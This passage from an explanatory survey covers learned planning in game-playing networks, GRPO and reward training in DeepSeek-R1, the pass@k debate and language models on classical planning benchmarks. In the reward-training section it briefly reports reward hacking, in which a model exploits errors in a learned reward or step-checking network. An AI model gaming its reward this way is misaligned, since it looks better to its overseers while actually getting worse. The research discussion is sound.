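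This is strong evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. It's weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results, because the experiments follow the correct line of play in puzzles the network gets right and don't show the network comparing that line with others. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they couldn't explain why the opponent's reply, the second move, mattered so much less.

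Leela also learned differently from DRC. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's network trains on visit counts from a tree search, as AlphaGo Zero's did. Leela shows that a network can take over some of a planner's look-ahead, while the DRC agent learned to plan from reward alone.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela's look-ahead determines its moves. They adapted the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and turns the numbers at an intermediate layer into a choice of move. They treated each layer as a separate player and found that play got stronger with depth, mostly near the end. The twelfth layer's choices had a rating of 1117, compared with 2268 for the full network.

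In many puzzles, an intermediate layer picked the winning move but the final layer picked a different one. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". They selected puzzles in almost the same way as Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

The network still looked ahead in these positions. The third move's destination had an unusually large effect, and probes could read the future moves, although the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network also rated its chances of winning higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

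The forgotten solutions tend to be risky. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the last layers apply a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

A push towards aggressive play should help with puzzles whose answers are mostly sacrifices, however the network found those answers. The evidence that it found them by looking ahead comes more from the probes and the copying experiments. But the override is clear, and it isn't what the network was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues calculate that the tree search would put almost all its weight on the correct move in these positions.

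This complicates the condition that plans influence action. In the forgotten puzzles, the future moves raise the probability of the right choice, but not enough for the network to make it. A test on solved puzzles alone would miss this, and finding a planning mechanism inside a network doesn't show how often that mechanism determines the network's choice.

### Small boards and convenient layouts

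On boards much larger than those it trained on, the Sokoban network's values along a route fade as the route gets longer, and the plan breaks off after about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve one 40-by-40 level by multiplying the relevant weights by 1.4. On another run with the same factor, the plan got stuck in a loop and other values changed chaotically. Their account of the mechanism doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no good reason.

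DRC and Leela each keep separate numbers for every square, so the researchers could guess where a future push or move would be stored. This layout may also help the networks. In DRC, a kernel naturally moves activity to a neighbouring square, just as a push moves a box. Sokoban suits a search from both ends because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. It also has no chance events or hidden information. A software project or a conversation has no such grid, and a plan for one could take a form that researchers don't think to probe for.

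Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more separately trained DRC networks. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and preliminary signs in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pacman. But all of these networks have a board-like layout and play grid games. In 2025, Bush and colleagues wrote that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered". *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) extends the search for implicit planning to more open-ended environments, but the detailed accounts of a learned planning mechanism still come from Sokoban.

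## DeepSeek-R1 and reward training for language models

The Sokoban network began with random weights, so it learned whatever planning it does from reward. A language model begins reward training after pre-training on trillions of tokens of text, including proofs, worked solutions and computer programs. If it then solves harder problems, it may have learned something new from the reward, or it may only have become more reliable at using what it learned from the text. Researchers have argued about this since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had learned to reason at length from reward, without worked solutions to copy.

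### From human preferences to checkable answers

The first rewards used to train language models came from human preferences, through a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, as in Swamy and colleagues' work. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022. The method suits qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no simple program can check. But a reward model only estimates what people prefer, and a language model can learn to exploit errors in that estimate, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests.

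A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. For a maths problem, the model puts its final answer in a box and a program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that preferences are subjective. Maths and code, however, have answers that a program can verify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this verifiability as one reason reward became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

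This check is almost as reliable as the score of a finished Go game, but it usually covers only the model's final answer. A correct number earns the full reward even if two mistakes in the reasoning cancelled each other out.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

DeepSeek's researchers developed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto algorithm for training with verifiable rewards. GRPO is a policy-gradient method whose baseline takes little compute to estimate. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline with a second network, usually about as large as the language model. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another.

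If the rewards for a group of $G$ answers are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the other six.

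| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets more weight than a routine one. When all eight answers to a question fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight fail in 85% of groups.

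The full objective also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the answer under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the update stops reinforcing a correct answer once that answer has become 20% more likely. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

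Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step, much as in Michie's matchboxes. This equal credit is one reason people complain that reward carries little information per attempt. DeepSeek also tried to reward individual steps, but found that steps were hard to define and check, and that the model could easily exploit the network that checked them.

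### R1-Zero, trained without worked solutions

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and called the result R1-Zero. It used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model followed this format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek estimates the cost at about $202,000 in rented computing, excluding pre-training.

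DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), a contest for strong high-school students. The model's accuracy per attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. The figure in the January preprint was 71.0%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%.

The 2024 contest took place before the base model's training cutoff. DeepSeek removed text that matched test questions word for word, but acknowledges that the filter can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 contest is a cleaner test. R1, the finished model DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, solved 75% of it.

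R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favoured length. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it gives its final answer, much as the thinking steps did for the Sokoban agent. DeepSeek caused part of the growth by doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

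The finished R1 also reasons for longer on harder problems. On a set of 2024 contest problems, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking the most common answer from 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens in total than R1 but hardly improved accuracy, because separate attempts can't build on one another.

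During training, R1-Zero also began to interrupt its own reasoning. Partway through one equation, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common after about step 8,000. These counts don't show how often the model found a real error, and longer answers have more room for such words.

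Self-correction can appear in a language model before reward training. Yue, Chen and colleagues gave a contest problem about the residents of a town to a base model with 7 billion parameters from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model calculated a negative number of residents, noted that this was impossible and tried again. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its base model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it used rewards to train a Qwen model released before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version trained to follow instructions, so reasoning copied from o1 can't explain the whole effect.

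When a model tries an approach, finds a flaw and backs up, its answer resembles a search written out in text, though planning puzzles test more directly whether the model can plan. DeepSeek had also tried a tree search in the style of AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the company couldn't train a value network good enough to guide the search. R1-Zero therefore has no outside search program and does any searching in the text it writes.

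### Distillation from a large model to a small one

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek started again from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a pre-trained model on chosen examples, in this case a few thousand readable solutions. It then alternated rounds of reward and supervised training. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME.

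After the first stage, fine-tuning on the few thousand examples, the model scored 59.0% without any reward training of its own. Those examples were too few to teach it much mathematics, so the base model probably already had most of the necessary knowledge but didn't tend to work through problems at length.

DeepSeek then used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller models on them. This method, called distillation, uses no reward. To compare the methods, the company also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for more than 10,000 steps.

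| Test, score per attempt | Reward training | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, contest problems | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Copying clearly worked better for the small model. But the solutions it copied came from a much larger model that had learned from reward, just as the chess network in Ruoss and colleagues' work needed Stockfish to do the planning first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reward training. In its early experiments, reward training failed to improve the AIME results of two smaller models, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

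### The pass@k test

A higher score per attempt doesn't show whether a model can solve new problems or only solves familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

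$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will probably fail on a single try, but it has a $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%$ chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). If reward training raises the success rate per attempt from 2% to 80%, pass@256 hardly changes because it was already close to 100%.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with reward-trained versions on maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

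In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on contest problems and tested it at several stages:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
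| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage can shrink because training concentrates probability on the solutions that succeed most often. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.05% on the second. The average score per attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 56%.

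On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training selects from what the base model can already do. They found the opposite for distillation, which raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

In some of their own results, the trained model does slightly better than the base model. On an easier benchmark, the network in the table had a pass@256 of 97.2% after 150 steps, compared with 96.2% for the base model. Another training algorithm kept coverage slightly above the base model's on all three problem sets in that experiment. "Bounded by the base model" therefore doesn't describe every run, although the overall pattern is clear.

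### Lucky guesses and what counts as an ability

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one guess is right rises to 23% with 256 attempts and to 64% with 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues allowed on the AIME. A base model with more varied answers would get more problems right by luck, so pass@k could overstate its ability.

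Yue and colleagues anticipated this. They removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 kept a similar shape. They also read the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. At least one solution was valid for five out of six AIME problems with the base model, not counting an ambiguous case, and for four out of six with the trained model. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

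Even a solution that looks valid can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues present the base model's answer to the problem about the town as an example of correct reasoning. The method is right, but in the final calculation the model uses 1,924 instead of 2,024 for a sum, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model gets the correct answer, 73.

Whether a model "can" solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could likewise have played a brilliant game by chance, yet nobody would say it already knew how to play Go. They defend their choice of $k$ by arguing that a few hundred attempts are feasible. Their claim is therefore about how far training moves a model,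 measured against a practical number of attempts. The change from 2% to 80% makes a useless model useful to someone who cannot pick out the correct answer among 256.

### Longer training and more varied problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including maths, code and logic puzzles. To keep training going without the model settling into a few habits, they penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and regularly replaced that copy with a newer one. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had.

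In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, by contrast, longer training reduced coverage. They used only 2,000 training problems, and 450 steps of 128 problems each would go through that set about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, the score per attempt rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which suggests that the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. The variety of the problems may therefore matter as much as the length of training. ProRL doesn't overturn the finding for maths, since coverage also stayed flat or fell on some of its maths benchmarks. It also started from a distilled version of R1, which had already been trained on long solutions from a stronger model.

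*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence for both positions. It examines 29 school-level maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reward training. Before this training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. About 86% of the internal changes the study tracked happened in the first 50 steps, and mostly concerned answer format. But when training restarted from an apparent plateau and ran for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with formatting errors ignored.

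### Whether reward can teach new combinations of skills

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary maths problems because nobody knows exactly what a base model was trained on, so some researchers use artificial tasks instead. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that transform strings of letters and first taught a model each function separately. If one function reverses a string and another doubles its last letter, applying both in turn to "cat" gives "tac" and then "tacc". After reward training on combinations of two functions, the model could handle unseen pairs and longer chains. Supervised training on the same data did not produce this ability. Selection could plausibly create something new by combining skills, because each part already works and training only has to reinforce the attempts that join them correctly.

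Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Skills learned through reward training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solution structures that had not appeared in training. The models learned calculations that split evenly into two parts before they learned long one-sided chains, some of which remained difficult.

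Other experiments found no such transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two maths skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. But OMEGA's training left out problems that combine the skills, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations directly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

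*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this to ordinary maths by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Including these pairs in reward training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46.4% to 73.7%. Accuracy was averaged over eight attempts, so the result doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains given several hundred attempts.

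Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the model needs some ability to combine skills before reward training starts:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems. When supervised training included two-part chains, reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without any such examples, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model had mastered the separate parts. The study notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.
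- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four string functions. Reward training alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations brought the model to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens in total.

GRPO can reinforce a combination of two skills only if the model already gets it right occasionally, such as once in a few dozen attempts. This could explain why studies with different starting models disagree, though none of them has tested the explanation across all the setups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, so that the model can start to solve the hardest ones.

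### What pre-training has to supply

The most direct way to test the role of the base model is to vary its pre-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) did this with artificial reasoning problems whose steps the researchers could check. Reward training raised pass@128, solving problems that had been out of practical reach, if pre-training had left room for improvement and the reward problems were at the edge of the model's competence, difficult but not impossible. If pre-training had already covered the tasks well, reward training mostly made success more reliable.

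These conditions explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used familiar kinds of maths problem, which may have been common in the Qwen models' pre-training data, while Yuan and colleagues' string functions were new by design. As of 2026, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' description of much ordinary maths training, but not the general claim that reward can never take a model beyond its starting abilities. Nobody has shown that reward training works on a problem where the model never succeeds and has no easier problems to build on.

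Researchers now study the loss of coverage as a problem in its own right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it mainly to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training settles on one approach too early and loses the others. The paper proposes a training method to preserve those rare solutions, but states that the method doesn't discover new ones.

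### Generalising and forgetting

Reward training may have advantages over supervised fine-tuning even when both teach the same task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how well models trained each way handled changed rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reward training raised per-step accuracy on the changed navigation task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. The model still needed some supervised training first so that it would answer in a usable format.

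A later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), disputes the general conclusion, using the same card game and Sokoban. It traces much of the failure to training prompts that always stated the same rules, so the model could get every training example right while ignoring the instructions. When the training examples included varied instructions and written-out reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or outperformed reward training. A collapse to 1.3% is therefore stronger evidence against training on narrow examples than against supervised learning in general.

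The evidence that reward training preserves old skills comes with a clearer explanation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task about equally well and found that those trained with reward had forgotten less than those trained on supervised examples. Models forgot more the further their answers on the new task had moved from their original ones. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two equally good styles and uses the first 90% of the time. Reward training doesn't push it to change, since both styles earn the same reward. Supervised training on a dataset written entirely in the second style forces a large change without making the answers more correct. Supervised examples constructed to require the smallest possible change caused even less forgetting than reward training, so the advantage comes from staying close to the original model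 rather than from reward itself.

This doesn't contradict the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found, because a model can keep its average skill at other tasks while losing rare solutions to the task it trains on. Reward training also doesn't protect every skill. DeepSeek's base model scored 58.6% on a test of following precise instructions, while R1-Zero scored 46.6%. The finished R1 scored 83.3%, after DeepSeek added instruction-following examples to the later stages of its training.

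## Language models on Blocksworld and planning competition problems

Maths tests usually check only a model's final answer, so a high score is weak evidence of planning. Researchers in automated planning use problems in which the answer is a plan and a program can check every step. In 2022 and 2023, they used such problems to argue that language models cannot plan. By 2026, the best language model solved about as many of them as the planning programs that had won the field's competitions.

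### A planning problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

Blocksworld, a standard example, has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, give the rule for picking up a block. The block must be on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and all three of those facts are false. In general, if $s$ is the set of true facts and action $a$ is possible, the next state is

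$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

The action removes the facts in $\text{del}(a)$ and adds those in $\text{add}(a)$.

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | All three on the table |
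| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

Completing half of the goal first doesn't work. An agent that immediately stacks B on C buries A under both. An agent that clears A and puts it on B has to take it off again before it can move B. Both mistakes waste moves but can be undone, unlike some bad pushes in Sokoban. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements, and ten blocks can form nearly 59 million.

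A program can check a plan without a known solution to compare it with. It starts from the initial facts, tests each action's preconditions, updates the facts after each action, and checks whether the goal is met at the end. In this problem, it would reject a plan that began with "pick up A" because C is on top of A. It accepts any valid plan, however unusual, so nobody has to judge whether the plan sounds sensible.

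Words such as "block" and "stack" appear in a great deal of text, so a language model may recall what people usually do with blocks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by replacing the names of objects, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings. "Unstack C from A" might become "q7 m2 k9". The rules stay the same, so a classical planner, a search program that works from the rules alone, does just as well. A drop in a language model's score suggests that it was relying on the names. The test is imperfect, because a model might recognise a familiar puzzle from its rules, and random strings may be harder to keep track of even for a system that does reason.

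### The case against planning by language models

The main critics were Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In early 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that two versions of GPT-3 and an open model called BLOOM produced valid plans only about 3% of the time. People did much better. The models' plans were still useful as rough drafts, since a planning program called LPG could repair them fairly easily.

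PlanBench includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. In another test, Valmeekam and colleagues showed each model a solved problem, then gave it the same problem with the parts of the goal in a different order. Copying the plan was enough to solve it, and InstructGPT-3 succeeded 77.8% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4. GPT-4 did worse at predicting the consequences of actions, which is one of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. Given a sequence of actions, it identified the resulting state correctly only 31.8% of the time.

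As of September 2024, the best model without special training in reasoning, Meta's Llama 3.1, solved 62.6% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. No such model reached 5% on a version with the terms renamed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that these models work by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles solutions to similar problems without working out what each action does.

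The researchers' best evidence comes from giving GPT-4 the renamed problems together with a translation of every name. GPT-4 can translate, and it solved about a third of the ordinary problems, so if it could combine the two skills, it should have recovered most of its original score. It solved only 10%. Whatever method GPT-4 used on the ordinary problems mostly failed when the names changed, though this doesn't prove that it never planned.

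o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's o1, did far better:

| Blocksworld test | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| 600 ordinary problems, 2 to 16 steps | 97.8% |
| The same problems, renamed | 52.8% |
| The same problems, renamed with random strings | 37.3% |
| 110 longer ordinary problems, 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% |

Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was a new kind of system and called its method approximate reasoning, but still criticised its reliability and cost. They changed 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal, and o1-preview recognised only 27 as unsolvable. For 54, it wrote a full plan anyway. When names in the problems were replaced with random ones, it also called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

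The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each. The language model took about 40 seconds per problem on the ordinary version and cost $42 per 100 problems. It also seemed to have a limit on how long it could reason, which may have lowered its scores.

### Pairing a language model with a checker

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, argues that language models should suggest candidate plans and supply approximate knowledge, while an outside program with correctness guarantees checks the plans. If a plan fails the check, the model tries again. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, such a system solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane.

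With a checker, even a model that finds a valid plan only once in 50 attempts is useful, because the checker can pick that plan out. The combined system never returns an invalid plan, though it may return none. But the checker tests plans only against the formal description of the problem, so if that description contains a wrong rule or leaves out a requirement, the checker can approve plans that don't work.

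These success rates belong to the model and the checker together, so they don't show whether the model plans by itself.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. They used four puzzles: Blocksworld, river crossing, jumping checkers and Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1.

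On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, using fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were ahead even with the same total token budget. On MATH-500, an older set of contest problems, the standard models instead caught up, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had used only part of their 64,000-token allowance. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

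*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, identified a serious error in the test's river-crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, there is no solution for six or more pairs, but the test included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. This invalidates those results, but not those from the other three puzzles.

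The objection about output limits is weaker. Moving $n$ disks in Tower of Hanoi takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes around 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a model would reach its output limit at 13 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short well before the real limit. In someone else's rerun of the puzzle, a model did stop, writing that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long.

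Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. But this program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have recalled it.

Listing the moves is also a poor test of planning. Once a solver knows the method, each move follows mechanically, and the only difficulty is avoiding mistakes. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the nine-disk puzzle about 60% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a model that gets 99% right. Small differences in accuracy can therefore look like a sudden collapse, although they don't explain why the reasoning got shorter. The experiments show that several models from early 2025 were unreliable on long puzzles, but they don't establish a permanent limit. Newer models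 have since produced much longer correct plans on other problems.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran the most demanding of these comparisons in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated May 2026). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains (families of problems with the same rules) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks.

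Each language model received the rules, the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validation program checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each system solved. Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner, was the strongest classical planner.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
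|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
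| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the original names and none with the names changed, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and 93. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement probably comes from its training in reasoning.

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small and depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three classical planners in each domain would solve 253 problems, more than Gemini solved. Each language model also had only one attempt per problem, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Gemini even did better on Transport after the renaming. It is safer to conclude that the best language model is now about as good as a leading planner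 on this mix of domains than that it has overtaken classical planning.

That is still a very large change from 2023, even after renaming. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems, so it still relied on names considerably, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, for instance identifying Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never named the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, its score should have dropped much more in the four it never named, but it lost seven problems in each group. This comparison assumes that the written reasoning would have revealed any recognition, and such text may not be a complete record of how a model reaches its answer.

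Several of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. A system that made an average of one mistake per 1,000 steps would complete a plan of that length without a mistake only about 18% of the time.

A long plan doesn't necessarily require much foresight, however. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method needs at most four actions per block and almost no search, whatever the arrangement. The test accepts any valid plan, so a reliable general procedure can score highly in some domains. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

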